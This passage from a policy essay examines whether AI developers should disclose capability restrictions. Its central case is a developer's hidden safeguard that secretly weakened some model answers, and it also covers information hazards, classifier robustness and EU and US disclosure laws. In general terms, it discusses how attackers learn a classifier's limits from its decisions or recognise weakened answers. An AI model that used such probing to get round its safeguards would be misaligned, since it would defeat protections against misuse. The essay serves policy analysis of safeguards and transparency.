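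If each affected request carries a notice, the researcher can report those tasks separately. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, did something similar with Fable 5's visible restrictions, labelling its result as Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8". The combination scored four points higher on the company's main index than Opus 4.8 alone.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* pointed out that outsiders could not check Anthropic's official scores if the restriction was hidden. If they got a lower score on a programming test, Anthropic could attribute the difference to the safeguard, and they could not tell whether that was true.

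### Reporting mistakes

Users can report a false positive only if they know about it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that such reports had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise, and that a hidden safeguard would remove this information and much of the incentive to improve. The visible classifiers drew many reports. Fable 5's safeguards flagged one commenter's question about results on a psychological test after accounting for participants' IQ. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

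Outsiders can also systematically measure the mistakes of a visible classifier. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unreviewed project, counted how often Fable 5's classifier refused to answer harmless academic questions and used Opus 4.8 for comparison. It warns that Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model, so any result may soon be out of date. Even this limited measurement would have been impossible with a hidden safeguard, which produces no refusals to count.

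Developers can look for mistakes themselves. Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days to help it deal with malicious use, and its staff could review a sample of flagged requests. This would catch obvious errors, but a reviewer who sees a question about a toxin may not realize that it came from a hospital. The user knows this and has a stronger reason to complain. This argument mainly supports notices at the time of use. A published false-positive rate would also help, but it would depend on the developer's judgement of which requests were harmless.

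### Safety and commercial motives

A developer can widen a restriction after release, and users may notice only that the model seems worse. If the developer described the restriction both before and after the change, users can compare the descriptions. In the system card for Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen a "wider safety margin" because the model was better at hacking, and that its classifiers would block some harmless uses as a result. It also said that Fable 5.1 would let every user search source code for security flaws, so customers could see that Anthropic had become more cautious in general but more permissive about this common task.

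Published criteria can also help outsiders judge whether a restriction serves safety or the developer's business. Anthropic gave both reasons for restricting help with AI development. It told Fortune that its ban on using Claude to build competing systems was standard across the industry, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes consumer terms that appear to cover training any machine-learning model, not just the frontier development that Anthropic said its safeguards targeted. If the classifier blocked a student training a small model, commercial protection would be the likelier explanation. If it blocked only very large training projects, the safety explanation would be more believable, although Anthropic's main competitors are also the ones running those projects.

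Disclosure would not settle whether such a restriction is fair, but people can only argue about that if they know the restriction exists. *Behold Mythos!* objects to it even when users get a notice, and compares it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build rival programs. Anthropic could answer that a rival word processor is harmless, while a powerful AI system without good safeguards may not be.

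Developers have legitimate commercial reasons to keep some details private. Bostrom uses the term "intellectual property hazard" for the risk that a rival firm obtains valuable knowledge and gains an advantage. A classifier's training examples may be expensive to produce, and a full account of a data filter could reveal a lot about the rest of the training data. But rivals can copy almost nothing from a sentence naming the restricted subject or a notice that the classifier has acted. Test scores show a model's performance, which companies already advertise. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose Fable 5's architecture, parameter count or training methods, so a company can describe its restrictions at length and still keep its most valuable secrets.

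### Information hazards

The security case against disclosure is that true information can help people cause harm. Bostrom calls this an information hazard and distinguishes many types. The table shows how five of them apply to capability restrictions.

| Type of hazard | What creates the risk | How disclosing a restriction might create it | Kind of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific data | Publishing a list of every document that a filter removed | A very detailed account of what the developer removed |
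| Idea | A general idea, even without details | Revealing that models can help with a kind of attack nobody had considered | Existence or size |
| Attention | Attention to something already known | Naming the field in which the unrestricted model is most dangerous | Existence or size |
| Enemy | Information that makes an opponent stronger | Letting an attacker learn where a filter's limits lie | Action on a request |
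| Signalling | What an action reveals about whoever takes it | Suggesting to investors that the model must be very powerful | Existence or size |

The attention hazard is most relevant to open-weight models, because anyone can train them further. Announcing that a subject was removed tells people which subject to restore. But anyone with the weights can find a large gap by asking the model questions, and they would still need to train it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues expected a shortage of good training text to be the main obstacle to restoring dangerous knowledge in their filtered models. Naming a broad subject, such as virology, would do little to overcome that shortage. A full list of the removed documents would be much more useful, because people could use it to find training text.

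Secrecy can attract attention too. Bostrom warns that "clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire", because an opponent who discovers a secret may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. If developers listed restricted subjects in every system card, one more entry would attract less interest than a leak about a secret restriction.

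He also says that he is only cataloguing possible harms, not weighing them against the benefits of information. One important benefit is that society can prepare for abilities that may soon become available elsewhere. For example, Anthropic published Mythos 5's ExploitBench score of 78% in June 2026, and in November Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a reported score of 74.7%. The companies may have tested their models differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, security teams that read Anthropic's results had about five months to prepare before anyone could download a model with a similar reported score. They would have learned much less if Anthropic had said that it restricted cybersecurity abilities but given no figures.

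Disclosures about released models leave out a growing share of what AI can do. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who say that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources also say that employees are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. If that happens, even a complete account of the restrictions in released models would understate AI's capabilities.

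### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system must remain secure even if the enemy captures it and learns its design, as long as the key stays secret. Many people must know the design for an army to use it, so it will probably leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a whole system.

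Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should assume their opponents already know the design, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it. A developer can therefore follow the principle and still keep some details private as an additional obstacle.

Data filtering fits the principle well. An attacker who knows exactly how a developer filtered a model still has to find the missing material and pay for further training. With an open-weight model, the attacker also has every parameter, so a restriction that works only while it is secret offers little protection.

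Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, fits classifiers less well because they have no exact equivalent of a key. The closest equivalent is the classifier's weights, which the developer can keep private and replace. But replacing them is slow, and Anthropic needed several weeks to rewrite the rules for its biology classifier, retrain it and test it. Attackers can also learn a little about which requests a classifier flags from each decision they see, whereas they learn practically nothing about a good cipher's key, however many messages they intercept.

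The principle therefore supports telling the public that a classifier exists and roughly how it works, since a safeguard that fails when people know this much was already weak. It doesn't show that developers can safely reveal every decision the classifier makes.

In the statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic says that visible safeguards "have to be robust". This implies that the hidden one did not need to be as robust, because attackers would not know when it had acted. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* dismissed this as security by obscurity, and predicted that it would fool ordinary users but not a foreign government. Another commenter doubted that, because someone who had never seen Fable 5's full ability in this field would have trouble recognising a weakened answer. Neither had any evidence from attacks on the actual safeguard.

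### Does disclosure help defenders more than attackers?

Computer security researchers often publish flaws once the developer has had time to fix them, so that other people can protect themselves. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when this reasoning works in other fields. They wrote about publishing AI research, but their questions also apply to disclosing which capabilities a developer has removed or restricted.

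They mainly ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether attackers could understand and use it. They describe the people who benefit most as being in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but unable to have discovered it themselves. For defenders, they ask whether an effective defence exists, how many people would work on it, and how difficult it would be to put in place.

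Some researchers think publication works unusually well for software flaws, because a developer can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

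Announcing that a restriction exists would help few attackers by this standard. Anyone can discover Fable 5's virology restriction by asking it about the subject, and a government weapons programme probably already assumes that leading models are strong in biology. Disclosure helps users and regulators more, especially when the developer has filtered the training data and the missing knowledge would otherwise look like an ordinary weakness of the model.

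A notice at the time of use is harder to judge because both attackers and legitimate users can act on it immediately. Attackers would struggle to get equally clear information another way. Governments with many specialists might manage without the notice, and complete beginners might not know how to use it, so it probably helps moderately skilled attackers most. Legitimate users can respond by switching to another model or applying for trusted access.

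Publishing detailed figures on an ability removed or restricted in a released model helps defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology. If a company reports that its unrestricted model can turn most known browser flaws into working attacks, browser makers can repair flaws faster. If it reports that the model can help design a virus, health agencies have fewer good options. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, and that HIV still has no vaccine. Suppliers of made-to-order DNA could still use a biological warning to improve their checks.

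Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered scientific results, code and model weights, all of which can help someone build a dangerous system. Disclosing that a developer has blocked a subject reveals far less, so their conclusion is a weak argument against such disclosures. They also deliberately leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress. A disclosure that slightly helped attackers overall could still be worthwhile because of its benefits to honest users.

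### Danger as advertising

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the weights of its larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Some critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get publicity.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe other objections to the decision. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised the delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team later published a similar model, he said they did carry dangers, but researchers needed access to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University made and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could easily do the same.

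OpenAI released the largest version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This made the original warning look excessive to some people. But nine months without clear evidence of misuse doesn't prove that the company was insincere, and it may have both feared misuse and enjoyed the publicity.

Anthropic faced the same accusation in 2026. *Behold Mythos!* reports that some observers saw the company's emphasis on safety as an attempt to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. Anthropic had a financial reason to give that impression. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it had confidentially filed to go public earlier in the month it released Fable 5.

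A vague announcement that a model is too dangerous to release in full is good advertising because nobody can check it. Test results for the restricted and unrestricted versions are easier to challenge, especially if independent testers can repeat the tests. Without such testing, even sincere experts can exaggerate a danger, as the discoverers of botulinum "type H" did. The objection that disclosure is advertising is therefore a reason to publish more about how much capability a restriction removes and to let outsiders check it. It is a weak objection to notices shown to people while they use the model, since few companies would choose to advertise by interrupting their customers.

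The restrictions also cost Anthropic business, which makes it less likely that they are only a marketing device. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company admits that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It could have claimed the model was dangerous without turning away so many potential customers.

### Documents that few people read

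A public disclosure can still fail to inform the people it affects. Bostrom describes an "information-burying hazard", in which irrelevant information makes relevant information harder to find. His example is a legal team that hands over so much material that its opponents cannot find the incriminating documents in time. Similarly, most Fable 5 users had no reason to open the long system card in which Anthropic described its hidden safeguard.

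But critics found the passage within hours, and journalists then told a much larger audience. A long document can inform the public this way if a few experts read it and report what they find. Experts are most likely to notice a restriction on their own work, and AI researchers are unusually likely to read system cards. A restriction that mainly affected nurses or chemistry teachers might have gone unnoticed for longer.

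The problem applies to statements about whether a restriction exists and how large it is. Developers can reduce it by putting the main facts in the launch post. A notice at the time of use avoids it altogether, because the user gets one relevant fact when they need it.

### Narrow hidden filters or broad visible ones?

Anthropic argued that a hidden filter can be narrower than a visible one and so affect fewer legitimate users. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the doubt that a hidden filter creates. Let $h$ be the share of legitimate requests that a hidden filter weakens and $a$ the average loss on each. Let $v$ be the share that a visible filter passes to a fallback model and $b$ the average loss on each. Finally, let $w$ be the share of requests whose users doubt the answer because a hidden filter might have acted, and $k$ the average cost of that doubt, such as the time they spend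 checking. The hidden filter is better for legitimate users only if

$$ha + wk < vb.$$

Suppose the hidden filter weakens the answers to 0.03% of legitimate requests, the visible one affects ten times as many, and each affected request loses one unit of value. The 0.03% comes from Anthropic's estimate for all traffic, and the other numbers are invented. Without counting doubt, the hidden filter loses 0.03 units per 100 requests and the visible one loses 0.3. But if the hidden filter makes users doubt 3% of answers, and each doubt reduces value by a tenth of a unit, it loses another 0.3 units and becomes slightly worse than the visible one. A small loss that affects many people can therefore outweigh the benefit of a narrow filter.

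Anthropic says it deliberately launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests, because developing a more precise one first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it introduced a narrower version that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Users could still see every fallback, which suggests that much of the original filter's excess breadth came from the quick release rather than from the filter being visible.

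The narrower classifier may also miss dangerous requests more often. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how often the classifier missed such research. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from better accuracy rather than from letting more dangerous requests through.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asked why, if hidden safeguards are harder to defeat, Anthropic hadn't used them for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse seemed more critical. One possible answer is that those fields have more legitimate users, and a secretly weakened answer could hurt them more. A doctor might act on poor medical information, or a company might leave a serious security flaw unfixed. If so, the argument for hiding safeguards is weakest where a wrong answer could directly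 hurt an honest user, even if misuse is most dangerous there.

A developer could test Anthropic's claim by running a visible filter and a hidden one on the same sample of past requests, without changing any answers. Reviewers who did not know which filter had flagged a request could judge whether it was harmless. Outside experts could then spend equal time trying to get past each filter while it was active, with only the visible one giving notices. If the hidden filter stopped as many attacks with far fewer false positives, that would be good evidence for Anthropic's claim.

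The test would also have to run for months, because attackers might learn to recognise weakened answers. Surveys and usage data could show how many legitimate users checked their answers more often or moved to other models. Anthropic replaced its hidden safeguard in the week it launched, which left little time to learn any of this. The company's view that it made "the wrong tradeoff" therefore rests more on users' reactions than on a published comparison of the filters.

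### Publishing the rule but concealing its use

Anthropic published its first rule on AI development but concealed when it applied, a compromise between openness and secrecy. This was better than the complete secrecy suspected in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, because people who disliked the policy could criticise it or use another model. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* thought publishing the rule also protected Anthropic, which would have suffered far more damage if an employee had later exposed a secret rule.

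People accept some secrecy in how public rules are enforced. Tax authorities, for example, don't reveal exactly how they choose which returns to examine, because some taxpayers would use that information to avoid scrutiny. But a taxpayer who owes more money gets a bill and can appeal it. Anthropic concealed the consequences as well as the detection method, so a researcher whose request the system wrongly flagged saw no decision to appeal.

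Shevlane and Dafoe suggest testing a decision about publication by asking, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" One company that secretly weakens a small share of answers may do limited harm, because users can compare its model with others. If every leading developer did the same, users would have no reliable model for comparison, and switching to another developer would not tell them whether their answers had been weakened.

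A developer might still defend the compromise for an exceptionally dangerous subject with very few legitimate users, but it would need to keep the rule from spreading to other subjects. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports Fable 5's answer to a question about Anthropic's policy. The proposed conditions were firm limits on scope, independent audits, and a way for verified legitimate users to find out when the safeguard had acted. A model's opinion has no special authority, and this one drew on articles Fable 5 had found online, but the conditions address the policy's main weaknesses. An auditor could check whether the filter stayed narrow, and the researchers most likely to trigger it by mistake could correct their results.

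Without such conditions, publishing the rule does little to help a user who has already received a weakened answer. A developer can reasonably keep a classifier's exact criteria secret to make it harder to evade. It is much harder to justify charging users full price for deliberately weakened answers and leaving them to rely on those answers.

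## What does the law require developers to disclose?

No AI law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois expressly requires a developer to tell users when a restriction has blocked or weakened an answer. European regulators can get a detailed private account of a developer's safeguards, and companies that build products on a model have a right to understand its limitations. The American state laws mainly require short public reports. General consumer law might apply if a company's silence makes its advertising misleading.

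These laws seldom mention removed or restricted capabilities directly, so whether a developer must disclose them usually depends on how regulators and courts interpret broader words, such as "limitations" and "restrictions".

### The EU AI Act

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act contains the main disclosure rule for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. A developer must keep technical documentation on a model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, if they ask. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Companies that want to build the model into their own products must get enough information from the developer to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

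A company that builds a laboratory assistant on a model can hardly have a good understanding of the model's limitations if it does not know that the developer filtered virology out of the training data or weakened some of the answers. Article 53 could therefore be read as requiring the developer to disclose both. But the article also protects trade secrets, and a developer could argue that a general warning about weak performance in some specialised fields is enough. No court seems to have decided between these readings.

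The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that these companies must get. It includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies and number of parameters, but nothing about removed or restricted abilities. The closest item is the requirement to describe the training data's "curation methodologies". Filtering out hazardous text is a form of curation, but a developer could describe its filtering in general terms without naming the subject it filtered out. This requirement doesn't cover classifiers or hidden degradation, which act on a finished model.

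A doctor or researcher who uses the model through an app isn't building a product, so they don't have this right. They can read the public training summary, but it covers the content the developer used, and Article 53 does not explicitly require the summary to list what the developer removed.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence with public weights don't owe this documentation to authorities or other companies unless the model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. A developer could therefore filter a subject out of a small model released this way without any duty under these provisions to say so. The Commission's consolidated text, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026, shows no changes to Article 53.

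Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code's *Transparency Chapter*, published by the European Commission, a company building on a model can ask the developer for any further information it needs to understand the relevant capabilities and limitations. The developer normally has 14 days to answer. This helps companies that suspect a restriction, but a company that blames its own software for poor results may never ask. The chapter only encourages developers to consider publishing the information.

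### The EU Code's reports to regulators

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code is for developers of models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The chapter's drafters assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

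The chapter's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, filtering requests and answers, and training a model to refuse or to "provide unhelpful responses". It doesn't say whether users must know that an answer is deliberately unhelpful. A developer that hides this from users therefore doesn't obviously violate the chapter, but it does have to tell the AI Office. Before releasing a model, it must prepare a Model Report that includes:

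- all the safety measures it has applied, and their limitations;
- the topics on which it intends the model to refuse;
- the different versions of the model, and how their risks and safeguards differ;
- how the model's training method and data differ from those of its other models;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards on and with the model "fully elicited", meaning after testers have tried to bring out its full abilities.

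The AI Office gets this report unredacted, unless a national security law requires redactions. It normally receives the report by the day of release, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

The duty to describe every safety measure is broad enough to cover hidden degradation. The list of refusal topics might not cover it, because a model that gives a weak answer hasn't refused. The report might not have to cover a purely commercial restriction, since that isn't a safety measure. Anthropic gave both safety and commercial reasons for Fable 5's hidden safeguard, so the AI Office could reasonably have expected the report to describe it.

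The Code doesn't specify how much detail developers must give about refusals. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that developers should include every detail that could significantly affect a systemic risk, because the purpose is to let the AI Office judge whether safeguards are appropriate. For example, a rule against helping someone obtain a biological weapon doesn't establish whether the model may still give general facts about such weapons. Chan suggests that the AI Office could look for omissions by comparing the report with the company's advertisements, safety tests and descriptions of data filtering. This is one researcher's interpretation, not an official one, and the policy brief was not formally peer reviewed.

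Chan also thinks developers must submit each product's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. A developer that weakens answers by altering prompts might say that instructions added after a user's request aren't part of the system prompt, but it would still have to describe them as a safety measure.

The Model Report is less useful for measuring what legitimate users lose through a restriction. The chapter's preamble describes reducing biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" as valuable, but developers are only required to report test results relevant to systemic risk. A developer could fully explain a virology filter to the AI Office without reporting how much worse the model became at vaccine research. If the developer had filtered the training data, the comparison with a fully elicited model would not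 reveal the loss either.

The law is also unclear about restrictions that a developer adds after release. The developer must update its report when it has reason to think that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. A material change in the model's capabilities is listed as an example of such a reason, but a new restriction would usually make the model safer. The developer might therefore wait for the next regular update, which it must make at least every six months for its most capable models.

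Developers have to publish only a summary of the report, and only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the safeguards at a high level, but developers can remove anything that would make the safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. The chapter doesn't require them to mark these cuts, so readers may be unable to tell a complete summary from a heavily cut one.

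### California's SB 53

California's law relies more on public documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. When a developer releases such a model, or a substantially modified version of one, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must include the model's intended uses and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses".

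A ban on weapons research in the terms of service is clearly a restriction on use, and a classifier that blocks every customer's virology questions probably is too. A removed capability is less clearly one, because customers may still use the model for virology, even though it does the work badly. A restriction that affects only certain accounts might not be "generally applicable". An example is the wider refusals that OpenAI trained into GPT-6 Astra for users it has flagged as high risk.

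Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took to follow their published safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A developer that removed knowledge of dangerous viruses from a model to prevent such an incident would arguably have to mention this in its summary, but perhaps only in a few words. Restrictions on helping rival AI developers are less clearly related to catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

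The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers only statements, so it doesn't require developers to disclose every restriction. It would apply if a developer said that a virology classifier was its only safeguard against catastrophic misuse while secretly weakening answers about hacking. It wouldn't stop the developer from overstating the model's ability at ordinary programming, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

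Readers learn more about redactions under California's rule than under the EU Code. A developer in California can cut information from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe the kind of information it cut and justify the cut, as far as it can without revealing what it needs to protect. It must also keep the full text for five years. For example, a system card might say that the developer left out details of one biological safeguard to protect public safety, so the public would know that the safeguard existed but not how it worked.

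A developer could try to avoid this by writing a summary vague enough that nothing needs to be cut. The law doesn't specify whether such vagueness counts as a redaction. It also lets developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so a filter added after release might not require one.

Anthropic's original description of Fable 5's hidden safeguard would probably have met the duty to report restrictions, because it was in the system card from the first day. Developers must publish the report "clearly and conspicuously," so a critic could object that one passage in such a long document was not conspicuous. Anthropic could answer that this requirement applies to the report as a whole. The law did not require Anthropic to notify individual users.

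Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, and only against developers above the revenue threshold. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents can report suspected violations, and the developer may not punish them for it. This protection is useful for exposing hidden restrictions, since staff may be the only people who know about them.

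### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to IRMI, an insurance and risk-management publisher, the act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York and uses the same $10^{26}$ threshold as California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the changes brought the act closer to California's law. The same doubts about removed capabilities will therefore probably arise in New York.

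*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has the power to make rules. If those rules specified what counts as a restriction, developers would have less room for interpretation. IRMI reports that only the attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act, so customers can't bring their own cases. Morrison Foerster puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

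Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says developers must publish a report that includes a model's intended uses and "generally applicable restrictions". As in California, they can include this in a system card.

Illinois's law differs mainly in requiring an outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to review their compliance. An auditor who can see internal records might find a restriction that the company left out of its public report. But the omission would be a violation only if the law required the company to report that restriction, so the audit doesn't settle whether developers must disclose removed capabilities. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement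 starts a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### Deceptive omissions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices whether or not they involve AI. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive.

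The standard makes only some omissions illegal. A company can mislead customers by telling them only part of the truth, or by staying silent when the circumstances imply something false. Complete silence on a subject is usually harder to challenge as deception. For example, a developer that secretly weakens a model's chemistry answers is more open to a deception claim if it advertises the model for drug discovery than if it makes no claims about chemistry.

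Fine print may not correct a misleading advertisement. Mondaq's *FTC Continues Crackdown On Subscription Businesses* describes a June 2026 FTC complaint against several online subscription services. The FTC considered the overall impression customers got, from the first advertisement to the payment page, and alleged that small or late disclosures contradicted more prominent claims about price. The case does not involve model capabilities, but the same reasoning could apply to a restriction that a developer mentions only deep in a system card.

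Fable 5's launch would be a debatable case. The launch post promised notice, which could have led customers to think that the model had no hidden restrictions. However, Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in the system card and expected it to affect very little traffic. The restriction may have been immaterial to most customers, but the FTC can consider the particular group that a practice affects, and the restriction could well have influenced AI researchers' choice of model.

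The FTC can also act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. Users can't avoid relying on a weakened answer if they can't recognise it. The agency would still have to show substantial harm, and the developer could argue that preventing dangerous misuse outweighs the harm.

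### A comparison with the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has a rule against hidden restriction, but it applies to online platforms and other hosting services, so it is only an analogy for AI models' answers. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a user's content because it considers the content illegal or against its terms must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. This covers demotion, in which a post stays online but the platform shows it to fewer people. The preamble also mentions "shadow banning", in which users don't know the platform has restricted them.

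The statement must explain what the platform did, the facts and rule behind the decision, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can challenge it. Under a similar rule for AI, Anthropic would have had to tell a researcher that an automated classifier had flagged their request as frontier AI development, that Fable 5 had given a weaker answer as a result, and where to complain.

The analogy works best for restrictions on individual requests, because a weakened answer, like a demoted post, looks normal to the person affected. It works poorly for data filtering, which involves no individual decision to explain. Another difference is that the Digital Services Act protects people who publish their own words, while a rule for AI would protect people who rely on a company's product.

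Platforms don't have to explain their decisions to people who spread deceptive commercial content in bulk. Developers could seek a similar exception for people who keep rewording a request to find a classifier's limits. This exception would be much narrower than Anthropic's initial approach, which withheld notice from everyone.

### One announced filter and one unannounced loss

A hypothetical case shows how differently the rules treat a filter on questions and a missing ability. A large American developer sells a model in Europe and the United States. It announces in its launch post and system card that a classifier blocks dangerous virology questions. To make attacks on infrastructure harder, it has also removed training data about industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and waterworks, but it hasn't told customers. A German company uses the model to build a maintenance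 assistant for waterworks. The assistant gives poor advice about control software, and the company blames its own design.

| Rule | Duty to disclose the virology filter | Duty to disclose the missing knowledge of control systems | Who would learn of the missing knowledge | Settled or arguable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Probably | Probably, because it affects the German company's product | Companies building on the model; authorities on request | Arguable; depends on the meaning of "limitations" |
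| EU Code, Model Report | Yes | Yes, as a safety measure | AI Office | Largely settled for companies that signed |
| EU Code, public summary | In outline | In outline, unless the developer cuts it | The public | Arguable |
| California, SB 53 | Probably, as a restriction on use | Perhaps, as a step to manage catastrophic risk | The public | Arguable |
| New York and Illinois | Probably as in California | Same doubts as in California | The public | Arguable, and not in force until January 2027 |
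| FTC deception standard | Only if silence would mislead customers | Only if silence would mislead customers | Customers | Standard settled; its application here is arguable |
| Digital Services Act | No | No | Nobody | Settled; it covers users' content on hosting services |

The German company has the strongest claim because the missing knowledge affects the product it is building. It could ask the developer about control systems, and if the developer had signed the Code, the company should normally get an answer within 14 days. An American engineer who used the same model through an app would have no such right.

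The outcome could depend on what the developer said publicly. If it announced that the virology classifier was its only safeguard against catastrophic misuse, it would have made a false statement about how it managed that risk, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty. If it advertised the model to waterworks engineers, the FTC would have a stronger case.

What the developer must disclose also depends on why the model lacks this knowledge. If a badly designed filter for another subject removed the text by mistake, the loss would not be a safety measure that the developer had to describe to the AI Office. If the developer hadn't noticed the gap, California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect it. Article 53 might still apply, because companies that build on a model need to understand its limitations whether or not the developer intended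 them, but the developer could explain the gap only if it had found it.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

By early December 2026, no regulator seemed to have brought a public case over an undisclosed capability restriction, but regulators had had little time to bring one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could not demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls under the general-purpose AI rules until August 2, 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force.

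A private lawsuit over limits on the amount of use, rather than the quality of answers, had got further. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that customers accused Anthropic of misleading advertising about how much they could use the most expensive versions of Claude. A federal magistrate judge in California dismissed part of the case but allowed the rest to continue, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading". This early ruling doesn't establish that Anthropic misled anyone, but it shows that customers can challenge how an AI company describes a product's limits without relying on a law written for AI.

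## What should a disclosure contain, and who should see which parts?

Current laws leave developers a lot of freedom in how they describe a restriction. A good description could fit on a short form with twelve standard fields, one form for each restriction. Developers could safely publish most of the fields, at least in outline, and would need to share just a few details, such as a classifier's exact rules, only with auditors and governments.

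### From model cards to system cards

The system card grew out of the model card, an older and much shorter document that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted developers to publish a standard card with each machine-learning model, so that users could compare models and policymakers would know what to ask about them. According to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), the card has nine sections, including ones on the model's intended use, training and test data, results and any ethical concerns.

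Mitchell and colleagues also wanted developers to report results for separate groups of people, to help readers judge whether a model would work fairly. Reports on capability restrictions need the same breakdown, because an average across all users can hide how often a classifier interrupts virologists.

System cards add tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards, and some run to hundreds of pages, but they have no common format. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes inconsistent reporting across leaderboards, model cards, research papers and company blogs, which makes it hard for readers to compare results or notice what a report omits.

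Researchers have proposed several standards for reporting tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria, in six categories, for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge existing reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three model reports that predate it. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a concise summary of test results that would make them easier to reproduce and understand.

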